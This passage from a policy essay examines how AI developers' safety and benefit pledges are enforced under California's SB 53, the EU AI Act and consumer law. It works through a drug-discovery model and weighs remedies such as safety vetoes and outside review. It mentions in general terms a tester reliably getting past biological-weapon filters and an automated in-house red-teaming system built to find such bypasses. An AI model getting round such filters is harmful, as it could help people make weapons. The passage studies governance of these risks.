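California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct law on the subject. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

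A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically violate SB 53. Lying about having kept that promise might violate the law if the lie concerned catastrophic risk.

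The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria that each company proposes for itself. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

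Consumer-protection law covers statements that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It would have an easy case against a company that advertises a safety filter it has secretly switched off. The case would be harder against a company that promised to pause, announced that it had changed its mind and then released a model, because the company disclosed the change before the release.

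All three sets of rules give companies a reason to write cautiously. Nobody can easily prove that a company broke a commitment it described as an ambitious, non-binding goal. Enforcement can make safety statements more truthful but also lead companies to promise less.

### Whether anyone can enforce a benefit pledge

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to deliver a cure, a database or a free tool. Safety therefore comes first on paper, because regulators can punish a company for a false safety statement but can do almost nothing if it neglects a pledge to help science.

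Only some promises of benefit are legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that sold an app by falsely claiming it detects cancer. A hospital could sue if a tool it had contracted for never arrived. California's attorney general can stop the OpenAI Foundation from spending charitable money on private profit, but that power doesn't oblige the foundation to spend a particular sum on curing diseases by a particular year. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation could argue that directors had ignored the public benefit entirely, but they would probably lose unless the neglect was extreme.

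No company has to release a model early to avoid a penalty for breaking a broad benefit pledge. If such pledges do make companies hurry, the pressure must come from customers, staff, investors or the executives' own convictions.

### One drug-discovery model under each rule

Suppose a new model halves the time chemists need to find a promising drug candidate. Testers can't rule out that it would also help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. The company has filters to prevent this, but one tester has found a reliable way past them, and the fix will take six weeks. A rival already sells a model with similar capabilities and weaker filters.

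Under a safety condition like the one in Anthropic's version 2.2, doubt about the model's abilities is enough to require the full safeguards. The filters don't meet this condition because attackers could consistently get past them. The company can't give everyone the complete model, but it can release a version that blocks risky biology questions or passes them to a weaker model. Vetted drug laboratories can have the complete model at once if access controls and monitoring give the same assurance the filters were meant to give. The six-week delay mainly affects unvetted chemists, perhaps at small universities.

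Under a pure weighing rule, the chief executive could release the complete model to everyone if he judged that faster drug discovery was worth the risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter, because the company still promises filters at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers, the programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. If the flaw leaves the new filters weaker than those, a general release would break the policy. If not, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve the release and publish their reasons.

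Suppose the yearly chance of a deadly attack is 1 percent with the rival's model on sale, and would be 1.1 percent if the company released its model too. If the company's model were the only one on sale, the chance would be 0.8 percent. A safety condition with a limit of 0.5 percent would forbid the release, but a rival comparison that allows an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points would permit it, because the model adds only 0.1. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the release if the rival comparison played a major role in the decision. At OpenAI, leadership could lower the required safeguards if its four conditions held, but the foundation's committee could still say no.

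| Rule | Complete model for everyone now | Complete model for vetted laboratories now | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety condition (Anthropic, version 2.2) | No | Yes, with equivalent controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Weighing rule (Anthropic, version 3.4) | Possibly, if the filters match the first generation | Yes, with access controls | The same two people |
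| Rival comparison (Anthropic, version 3.4) | Possibly, on the same condition | Yes, with access controls | Board and trust as well |
| Safety condition with a rival exception (OpenAI) | Only if the exception applies | Yes, with sufficient safeguards | Leadership, unless the foundation's committee objects |

Vetted access removes most of the conflict in this example, because drug companies are few and easy to identify. It would help much less with a model whose benefits depend on millions of people using it, such as a health adviser for places without doctors.

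### Remedies

#### Separate budgets

A company could reserve staff and computing power for safety and bar other projects from taking them. Anthropic came close in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it expected that meeting its security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap.

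OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge to its Superalignment team shows how such a promise can fail. The company would need to state the total, the period and the team, and let an outsider check that it kept the promise. Even a well-protected budget wouldn't help if the launch date left too little time to use it.

#### A safety veto

A company could give the power to stop a launch to somebody whose pay and career don't depend on it. OpenAI's foundation committee has this power on paper. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions together with the chief executive, but is also an employee. Williams and Freund propose requiring board approval for any model above a set capability level, which would take few resources and would mean more people have to agree.

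A veto holder may be too cautious, for the same reasons as the officials whom critics blamed for slow drug approvals. One fix is to make a veto expire after, say, 30 days unless its holder explains in writing what is still unresolved. The board could overrule the veto, but would have to say so publicly.

#### Published reasons

Risk Reports already provide much of this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned models into numbered claims with stated degrees of confidence, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers can at least see which step they disagree with. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

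Publishing non-binding goals also seems to help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of all outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The company declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. Its speed is more impressive than its reported success, because Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

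The most useful reform of benefit pledges would be to hold *B* to the same standard as *R*. A company that defends a release by pointing to new drugs would state who will benefit, by when, and how much of that benefit a rival's model would provide anyway. A year later, it would publish what happened. Executives whose forecasts of cures kept failing would find it harder to defend a release with another forecast.

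#### Outside review

Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are sensible. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its people, and the trust must approve each reviewer. They get 30 days to comment publicly and may criticise the company as long as they keep its secrets. These rules avoid some of the problems that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

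Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, so their comments may arrive after the decision. It says it may later require the review to come first. The topics reviewers must cover are mostly about risk. They can say if they think the promised benefits are exaggerated, but nobody is required to check. An easy improvement would be to add one person who knows drug development to the review of a model sold on its promise for medicine.

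Outside reviewers can't solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its safety condition, because they have no power over its competitors. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei has since outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. If a law imposed the same safety condition on every frontier developer, a company could no longer defend a risky release by saying that its rivals would go ahead anyway.
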